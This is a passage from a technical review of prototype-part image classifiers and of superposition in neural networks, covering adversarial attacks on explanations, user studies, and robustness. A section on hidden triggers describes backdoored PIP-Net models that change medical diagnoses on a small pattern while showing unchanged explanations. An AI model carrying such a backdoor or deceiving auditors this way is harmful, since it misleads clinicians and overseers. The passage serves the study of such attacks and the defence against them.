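Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns its features and prototypes together. The loss penalizes wrong labels, pulls some patch of each picture towards a prototype of its own class, and pushes patches away from the prototypes of other classes. The second stage, called projection, replaces each prototype with the feature vector of the nearest patch in a training picture of the same class, so a user can look at a real patch for every prototype. The third stage adjusts the final weights and pushes those between a prototype and other classes towards zero, so that the answer depends mainly on what is present rather than what is missing.

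Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.0001 and the network has only three prototypes. The table gives invented distances for a picture of a red-bellied woodpecker.

| Prototype | Squared distance to closest patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied woodpecker's head | 0.001 | 6.81 |
| Red-bellied woodpecker's wing | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Another woodpecker's head | 0.1 | 2.40 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, the red-bellied woodpecker class scores 11.42 and the other class scores 2.40. The explanation would show each match as a pair of patches, and the head would contribute 60% of the higher score. In a real example from Chen and colleagues, the head scored 6.499 and the wing 4.392.

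Prototypes lower accuracy only slightly, if at all. On cropped pictures from CUB, a standard set of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet reached 79.2% with ResNet-34, compared with 82.3% for the same network without prototypes. With VGG-16, it did slightly better than VGG-16 alone.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype-part networks, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the last layer is simple, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, so an auditor can recalculate the last layer's sum by hand, as with ROCK's rules. The third is less certain because the network compares feature vectors, while the user compares parts of an image.

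### Matches that people would not make

For the explanations to make sense, patches should have similar features if and only if they look alike to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that this can fail in both directions.

They first used PGD with a budget of 8/255 to move a match to the wrong place. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the picture before the attack. Afterward it matched the stomach, with higher similarity, although the network still predicted the correct species. They then tried to move each of the five strongest matches in 200 pictures. At least one moved in 99.5% of the pictures with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Measuring accuracy under attack would not reveal this problem, because an attacker can corrupt the explanation without changing the answer.

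Adversarial training reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but clean accuracy fell by about 20 points, to 56.3% and 58.8%. The lower rates may be underestimates, since Hoffmann and colleagues tried only one kind of attack.

Their other experiment involved no attacker. They saved the pictures of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint traces that people barely notice. The networks classified 80% to 82% of test pictures correctly when the same species were compressed as in training, but only 45% to 50% of the uncompressed originals. The networks had clearly learned to use the traces, yet the explanations still showed matching pieces of birds, so a user looking for bias would have found nothing wrong. Compressing training pictures at random, regardless of species, largely restored accuracy and made the similarities more stable, but did not remove the problem completely.

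### Evidence from outside the highlighted region

ProtoPNet marks each match with a box on the picture, but a feature vector in a late layer can respond to much of the picture, so some of the evidence may lie outside the box. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested this by attacking only the pixels outside the box around the strongest match. Similarity to the prototype fell by an average of 23.7%, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%, which shows that the boxes did not contain all the evidence.

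Much of this problem was easy to fix. Covering random rectangles in the training pictures reduced the loss of similarity to 5.0% and raised clean accuracy to 78.6%. Sacha and colleagues also added a training penalty for any difference between the match on the whole picture and the match when only the highlighted region was visible. With both methods, similarity fell by only 1.7% and accuracy by 2.5 points. The attack could change pixels by much more than the usual 8/255, so the test was fairly demanding.

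The problem can be worse in transformers, which pass information between distant patches. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) processed each highlighted region separately, so that it received no information from the others. They then retrained the last layers to let the models adapt. The table shows accuracy on CUB. ProtoViT is a prototype model designed for transformers, and PDiscoFormer finds parts without labels.

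| Model | Whole picture | Separate regions | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet on a transformer | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |

These losses don't measure exactly how much of each decision came from outside the regions, because a network may also do badly on isolated pieces that it never saw in training. ProtoViT's regions also cover only about 16% of the picture. But when Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a region with the picture's average colour, ProtoPNet still assigned the region 83.7% of its original evidence, so most of that evidence must have come from outside the region.

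A large version of another model, by Zhu and colleagues, shows how misleading this can be. Its explanations highlighted regions of the bird, but it identified 90.0% of 300 birds correctly from the patches it treated as background and only 9.3% from the patches it treated as the bird.

### Car parts and hidden triggers

Someone who controls the training can even choose what the explanation shows. In *Birds look like cars* (2025), Baniecki and Biecek replaced all the prototypes in a ProtoViT bird classifier with patches from pictures of cars. They chose the car patches whose features were closest to the original prototypes, then briefly retrained the network. The best version classified 85.7% of the birds correctly, down from 87.2%. In another version, which classified 83.6% correctly, one explanation matched a small seabird's eye to a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

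This shows that a bird classifier can be accurate even if its prototypes have nothing to do with birds, though it is not a practical way to deceive users, who would notice the cars. Many of the matches seemed to depend on colour. A network with real bird prototypes may rely on colour just as much, but people are less likely to question a match between two wings.

Their backdoor attacks are a more realistic danger. They retrained PIP-Net, another prototype network, to change its diagnosis whenever a small pattern appeared in a corner of a medical image. They also trained it to give the same explanation with and without the pattern. In one version for skin lesions, the pattern changed 91.0% of the predictions, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. In a second attack, they let the explanation change so that it could show plausible evidence for the wrong diagnosis,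 and 97.3% of the predictions changed.

Checking the prototypes in advance would not expose such a backdoor, because the pictures that display them don't contain the pattern. Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottleneck models as a safer choice. These models predict labelled concepts, such as wing colour, and classify from those, so a user can at least compare a named concept with the picture. However, nobody had tested backdoors on these models at the time, and Tomczyk and colleagues note that the concepts can also carry hidden information about the class.

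### Whether people can tell right from wrong predictions

An imperfect explanation could still help people notice mistakes. In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested this with 950 people, split evenly across 19 studies. The studies of bird pictures compared ProtoPNet with three other methods. Grad-CAM makes a heatmap of the regions that most affect an ordinary network's answer. BagNet's heatmaps show the evidence from each small patch, and ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

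In one task, participants saw a single explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations. The last column of the table covers only pictures that the network classified correctly.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species chosen from four |
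|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With ProtoPNet, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. If half the predictions were right, their judgements would have been about 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better at choosing among four species, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, but this may only show that people can recognize which species the network predicted. When a network explained with Grad-CAM was wrong, participants chose the correct species 26.4% of the time and the species the network predicted 53.6% of the time.

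Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar the matched patches looked. These ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06) and no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's. Participants still valued explanations enough to want a model without them to be, on average, 6.2 percentage points more accurate before using it for low-risk tasks, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

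The participants were not bird experts, and experts might notice more, but the evidence from medicine is not encouraging. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, found only one study that tested prototype explanations with clinicians. In that study, Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound pictures. Seeing a prototype model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but seeing its explanations as well did not significantly reduce it further. The explanations made the clinicians more confident, and some clinicians did worse with them.

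Other studies have had better results on different tasks. In *ProDG* (2026), people did better than chance at picking which of two prototype explanations fitted an ImageNet picture, when the other used randomly chosen classes. That is much easier than spotting a plausible mistake. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two groups of 25 people judged a program that drove a simulated racing car, and the group that saw prototypes anticipated failures better than the group without explanations. Those prototypes were whole driving situations, so the result supports explaining by example more than explaining by parts.

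### A design that keeps parts separate

Tomczyk and colleagues' own model, IsoPartFormer, prevents information from passing unnoticed between parts. It separates the object from the background and divides it into up to six parts, which it learns to find without labels. A transformer then processes each part alone and each of the 15 possible pairs together. With all six parts present, the score for class $c$ is

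$$z_c = \sum_k s\,w_k\big(\cos(f_k,P_{ck})-1\big) + \sum_{u<v}\frac{s'}{15}\big(\cos(f_{uv},Q_{c,uv})-1\big).$$

Here $f_k$ describes part $k$, $P_{ck}$ is the class's prototype for that part, and $w_k$ is the share of the object that the part covers. The second sum does the same for pairs, and $s$ and $s'$ are learned constants. Each term depends only on the pixels of its own part or pair.

The model reached 91.9% on CUB, compared with 92.6% for a version that let information pass freely. The contributions in its explanations also closely predicted the effect of removing a part, with a rank correlation of 0.94, while no competing model scored above 0.34. Part of this advantage comes from the test itself, which removed parts in the same way that the model adds them. When the researchers painted over the pixels instead, the correlation was still 0.90.

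Accurately showing what caused a prediction did not clearly help people detect errors. In a pilot study with 33 participants, people judged whether predictions were right with 53.4% accuracy using IsoPartFormer and 64.6% using Grad-CAM, where guessing would give 50%. When they chose among four species, accuracy was higher with IsoPartFormer (43.4%) than with Grad-CAM (40.4%), but that difference could easily be chance. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer can still look convincing, especially to someone who doesn't know the species.

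A part-based explanation may be more useful to people who know the subject. When IsoPartFormer mistook a Boeing 747-300 for a 747-200, its explanation attributed the answer mainly to the front of the fuselage, where the upper decks of the two variants differ, so an aircraft expert could see what to check. Baniecki and Biecek point out that PIP-Net's explanations can reveal a simple backdoor by highlighting the trigger, provided that the attacker hasn't trained the network to hide it. ProtoPDebug, a method by Bontempelli and colleagues, goes further and uses people's feedback on prototypes to correct the network. These examples suggest that parts could help people find and fix biases, but they are not controlled tests of whether people do so.

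### What an audit by parts has to establish

An auditor needs to know that each part label is correct, and a few well-chosen pictures can't show this. ProtoPNet's prototypes have no names, so the user has to guess whether a match concerns the shape of a wing, its colour or something else. Tomczyk and colleagues measured how consistently each model's parts covered the same region of a bird across pictures. ProtoPNet scored 2.5 out of 100 and IsoPartFormer scored 67.8. If a model has named parts, the auditor can compare the labels with outlines that people drew, as in the work on part segmenters.

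The decision must also depend on the part. To test this, the auditor should delete the part and compare the change in the class scores with the contribution that the explanation gives. Checking only whether the answer changes is too crude, since removing a single part changed IsoPartFormer's answer for only 2% of pictures. The auditor should also change the rest of the picture to see whether the part's contribution stays the same. Swapping parts between pictures can reveal more. When Tomczyk and colleagues gave a Brewer's blackbird the red-shouldered wing of a red-winged blackbird, IsoPartFormer classified it as a red-winged blackbird.

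Both properties have to hold under attack, so testing them means attacking the explanation as well as the answer. Hoffmann and colleagues moved the parts shown in the explanation without changing the answer. In Sitawarin and colleagues' segmentation model, the part labels and the answer became wrong together, so their agreement didn't show that the answer was right. An auditor should also search for attacks that change the answer but leave the explanation looking normal. Backdoors are harder to rule out because the auditor may not know what the trigger looks like, so the auditor should also consider who trained the model and on what data.

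Keeping parts separate could make it possible to guarantee robustness, at least against patches. Each bracket in IsoPartFormer's formula lies between −2 and 0. A patch that stays within part $k$ affects only that part's term and five of the 15 pair terms, so it can change a class's score by at most $2sw_k + \tfrac{2}{3}s'$. It could not overturn a lead of more than twice that amount. This argument assumes that the patch doesn't change the boundaries between parts, but the networks that draw them take the whole image as input. Tomczyk and colleagues kept the original boundaries fixed in their tests, so an attacker who can move them might still change both the explanation and the answer.

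## Networks that store several features in one neuron

Some ordinary networks learn to build objects out of parts without any part labels. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues showed this in *Zoom In* (2020) by examining the weights between neurons in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet. One neuron in a middle layer detects cars using input from neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights depend on position, so windows excite it near the top of the area it covers and wheels excite it near the bottom.

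Another group of neurons recognizes dogs' heads. It has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads. These pathways inhibit each other, then feed into neurons that respond to both directions. Some neurons in the group detect a head joined to a neck only when the head is on the correct side. Olah and colleagues point out that the network could have detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout instead. These circuits are selected examples, so they don't show how much the network relies on the arrangement of parts overall.

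The layer after the car detector spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, and has no comparable neuron for cars. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it saves neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers can usually distinguish them. A neuron that responds to unrelated things is called polysemantic. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars.

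Polysemantic neurons make a network harder to understand. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weight between them represents 25 possible connections. Sharing a neuron between features might also make a network easier to attack, because a small change to one feature also changes the signal for the others. If so, the two problems partly share a cause, and separating the features might reduce both.

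### Five times as fragile

A simple calculation shows how merging could matter. Suppose that a class includes $m$ kinds of picture, each with its own feature. The features lie in perpendicular directions $u_1, \dots, u_m$ of length 1, and a picture of kind $i$ is the vector $s\,u_i$. A merged neuron adds up all the directions:

$$r(x) = (u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_m)\cdot x.$$

Its response to a picture of the first kind is $s$. An attacker can reduce this response to zero by subtracting $s/m$ from every feature, a change of Euclidean length $\sqrt{m}\times s/m = s/\sqrt{m}$. If a neuron responds only to $u_1$, the attacker has to remove that whole feature, a change of length $s$.

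With 25 features and $s = 10$, the attacker can silence the merged neuron by subtracting 0.4 from each feature, a change of length 2. Silencing the single-feature neuron takes a change of length 10, so the merged neuron is five times as fragile.

The calculation leaves out the rest of the network. Suppose the other class also has 25 features, each with its own neuron, and the network adds up their responses. The attacker can then add 0.4 to each response, which produces a total of 10 and a tie between the classes. This change also has length 2. Separate neurons therefore help only if the network ignores weak responses, for example with a threshold.

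It also assumes that each picture contains only one of the features, but parts of an object usually appear together. If a picture contained all 25 features, the merged neuron's response would be 250, and silencing it would take a change of length 50. This would make it five times as robust as a neuron for a single feature, for much the same reason that voting helps the five part detectors. So merging is harmful when the features are alternatives, such as different breeds of dog, but can help when they are parts of the same object.

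Finally, the attacker here changes the features directly. In a deep network, a small change to the pixels might change a feature a lot, whether or not that feature has its own neuron.

### Why training merges features

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved that ordinary training can produce merged neurons of this kind. The data consist of $k$ clusters, divided between two classes. Each input is the centre of one cluster plus random noise, and the centres are perpendicular vectors of length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. The network has one hidden layer, with enough neurons for each cluster to have its own.

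When training uses only the two class labels, gradient descent gives every neuron for a class nearly the same weights, proportional to the average of that class's cluster centres. The network classifies almost all clean inputs correctly, but a perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/k}$ (ignoring constant factors) makes it misclassify almost all of them. A network with separate neurons for the clusters could withstand perturbations of length about $\sqrt{d}$, which is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{k}$, as in the calculation above.

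Li, Pan and colleagues also proved that finer labels solve the problem in this setting. They trained a network to identify the cluster, then added up the cluster probabilities for each class. Gradient descent gave each neuron a single cluster, and the network reached the best possible robustness, up to a constant factor. Finer labels alone don't guarantee this, because a network can identify every cluster correctly while its neurons still mix clusters from the same class, which makes it fragile. The proof therefore depends on which solution gradient descent finds.

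The theorems assume that $d$ grows at least as fast as $k^{10}$, which is far more dimensions than most data have. But the same patterns appeared in an experiment with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions. To test real images, the researchers merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five, and the digits of MNIST into odd and even. For each dataset, they trained one ResNet-18 with the two group labels and another with all ten labels, then measured how accurately each predicted the group. The network trained with ten labels was more accurate under PGD on both datasets, but the researchers didn't test stronger attacks.

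Li, Pan and colleagues consider this consistent with the gains from part labels that Sitawarin and colleagues and the *PartImageNet++* team reported. The connection is loose because Li, Pan and colleagues' finer labels distinguish alternatives within a class, whereas part labels mark things that appear together. Their theory also concerns ordinary training, and without adversarial training, Sitawarin and colleagues' part model had no accuracy under attack. A closer test would be to train one network on the 158 classes of Part-ImageNet and another on its 11 groups, both without part labels, and compare how well they recognize the groups under attack.

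### Five features in two dimensions

Unlike feature averaging, which can happen even when a network has plenty of neurons, superposition happens when a network has too few. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines it as representing more features than there are dimensions, and studies it in small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it.

In one example, the network has to store five features in two dimensions. If the features are often active, it keeps the two most important ones and drops the rest. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, it stores all five as directions 72° apart, like the corners of a pentagon. These directions can't all be perpendicular, so the features interfere with each other. If $a_1, \dots, a_5$ are the strengths of the features, numbered around the pentagon, reading off the first one gives

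$$a_1 + 0.31\,(a_2 + a_5) - 0.81\,(a_3 + a_4).$$

Usually at most one or two features are active, and the network can filter out weak interference with a threshold. But an attacker can change several features at once so that their interference adds up. If the attacker can change each feature by up to $\delta$, raising features 1, 2 and 5 and lowering 3 and 4 changes the reading of feature 1 by about $3.24\,\delta$. Without interference, it would change by only $\delta$. If the limit is on the $L_2$ norm of the change, interference increases the effect by a smaller factor, about 1.58.

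Larger networks have much more room to store several features in one neuron, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Each pair of features may interfere only slightly, but an attacker can combine many of these small effects.

### Superposition and attacks in small networks

Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition developed, and that vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They called the evidence preliminary and said it was very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

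Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They trained 30 networks that each compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units. To vary the amount of superposition, they used data in which features were active between 10% and 100% of the time, since rarer features lead to more superposition. An attacker could change the input by 10% of its average length. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, though it dipped when the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

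They then trained the networks adversarially, which reduced both vulnerability and superposition. In one comparison, features in the ordinary network interfered with each other about twice as much, on average, as those in the robust one. But robust networks were often harder to attack than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too. The main experiments used a one-step attack for both training and testing, and a stronger attack might have found more weaknesses in the adversarially trained networks.

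*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026), a follow-up, suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding features. In one experiment, 30 of the 100 features were 30 times as large as the other 70. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 smaller features at all four levels of sparsity, while the ordinary network dropped none at two of those levels. Because these features were so small, the network lost little by dropping them. In a real classifier, some fragile features might be useful, which could help explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

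In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used a small classifier for which they could calculate the correct answer after any perturbation. The input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network passes this evidence through a narrow layer. When the layer had one dimension per class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

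The table shows accuracy under attack as the number of classes per dimension increases.

| Width of the narrow layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The attacks also took the form expected from interference. Stevinson and colleagues used the network's weights to calculate the most damaging perturbation, and PGD found perturbations in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97). Interference can also explain why an attack on one network often works on another. When the training data led different networks to arrange their features similarly, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the arrangements varied freely.

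### Evidence from real image classifiers

Researchers don't know the full list of features in a real network, so they can't measure its superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary. More superposition should make this description less accurate. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet-18s trained against $L_2$ attacks of different strengths and found that, with the same number of directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately.

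They could think of no other explanation for this result. Another possible explanation is that a robust network's activity varies in fewer ways, which would make the activity easier to reconstruct whether or not the network's features overlap.

Gorton and Lewis also found that attacked pictures activated more dictionary features than clean ones, as expected if attacks work through interference. In the last group of layers, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. However, an autoencoder may need more features to describe any unusual activity, so the increase doesn't prove that interference caused the errors.

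Stevinson and colleagues changed the amount of interference in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 by varying the width of the layer just before its output. The table gives the average overlap between the directions for different classes, followed by clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD at 2/255.

| Dimensions per class | Overlap | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
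| 0.3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

With the narrowest layer, interference predicted the side effects of an attack well (the average correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89). For example, an attack that changed the network's answer from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as the overlaps predicted. With the widest layer, the average correlation fell to 0.16.

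Reducing the overlap to a fifth, however, raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 points. The attack succeeded on about 85% of the pictures that the network originally classified correctly, up from about 80%. Stevinson and colleagues use these results to argue that lost capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability, since accuracy on randomly corrupted pictures rose along with clean accuracy. But the results are also evidence that interference in the final layer isn't the main reason this network is vulnerable. Superposition in earlier layers might still be important, because the experiment didn't remove it.

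The small networks show that superposition can cause adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that adversarial examples require superposition, and nobody has yet measured how much of a real classifier's vulnerability it causes.

### Whether adversarial training makes neurons easier to understand

If adversarial training reduces superposition, individual neurons should become easier to understand. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people than those of ordinary networks. It also warns that such claims rest mostly on visualizations.

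Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people understand individual units (neurons or channels). They chose 84 units at random from each of nine networks. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little, then said which of two new pictures would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The example pictures were either real photographs or synthetic images generated to activate the unit as strongly or as weakly as possible.

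People did substantially better with synthetic examples from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with those from an ordinary one. With photographs, they scored around 80% on both, and few of the differences among the nine networks were statistically significant. This suggests that adversarial training mainly improves the synthetic images. The method for making them follows the network's gradients, which tend to produce noisy patterns in an ordinary network. Photographs avoid this problem, so they better test whether the units themselves are easier to understand.

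Even 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new pictures were the most extreme in the whole dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme pictures, scores fell sharply for the two networks they tested this way. They did not run this harder test on the adversarially trained network, so it may have an advantage that did not show up in the easier test.

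None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the network with the car detector. Examples from GoogLeNet may therefore make current classifiers seem easier to understand than they are.

The experiment assumes that individual units are the right things to examine. A network could have fewer features in superposition and still spread each feature over many units. To find out whether less superposition makes a network easier to understand, it would be better to test people on the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds in an ordinary network and in an adversarially trained one.

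### Separating features after training

A sparse autoencoder can separate merged features without retraining the network. For example, it might find one direction for cars and another for dogs in a layer where the same neurons respond to both. But a better description of the layer's activity doesn't make the network more robust. If an attack has changed that activity, an accurate autoencoder will reproduce the change, and the later layers will make the same mistake.

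Stevinson and colleagues checked this with a CLIP model. They took 10,000 pictures that the model classified correctly until an attack with a budget of about 5/255 fooled it. They then replaced the activity of one layer with a reconstruction from an autoencoder, which described the layer's 768 numbers using a dictionary of 49,152 features.

| Layer replaced | Clean pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
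| None | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 99% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% |
| 8 | 99% | 1% |
| 11 | 86% | 11% |

Only the replacement in layer 11 corrected more than a few of the errors, and it also caused errors on 14% of clean pictures. The attack wasn't designed to fool the autoencoder, so an adaptive attack would probably do more damage.

Results for language models are slightly more encouraging. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that inserting an autoencoder weakened attacks designed for the original model, especially when the autoencoder used few features. Inserting it in early layers gave the most protection but could also disturb the model's normal behaviour. The experiments mainly tested whether attacks transfer from the original model to the modified one, and an attacker who knows about the autoencoder can design an attack for the modified model.

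*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that small changes to the input could also alter which concepts the autoencoder appeared to detect in several language models. An attacker could therefore mislead an auditor who relied on these concepts, much as they could mislead a user of ProtoPNet's prototypes.

Building separate or sparse features into a classifier is more promising than adding a description afterwards. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, did this with sparse principal component analysis, which summarizes a picture with features that each depend on relatively few pixels. If the classifier is linear, they can calculate a perturbation size that is guaranteed not to change its answer. For two classes and an $L_\infty$ budget, this is

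$$\epsilon < \frac{|\text{score}|}{\|W^\top u\|_1},$$

where $W$ turns pixels into features and $u$ contains the classifier's weights. The denominator is the total influence of all the pixels on the score. Sparser features tend to make it smaller, which leaves an attacker with less to exploit. In their experiments, sparse features also improved robustness with nonlinear classifiers, to which this guarantee doesn't apply. But a feature that depends on few pixels need not correspond to a wheel or a head.

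Sparse autoencoders could still help test the link between parts and superposition. Researchers could train them on the two adversarially trained ResNet-50s from *PartImageNet++*, one trained with part labels and one without. Comparing the two would show whether part labels lead to features that are easier to separate, and whether more of those features correspond to parts.
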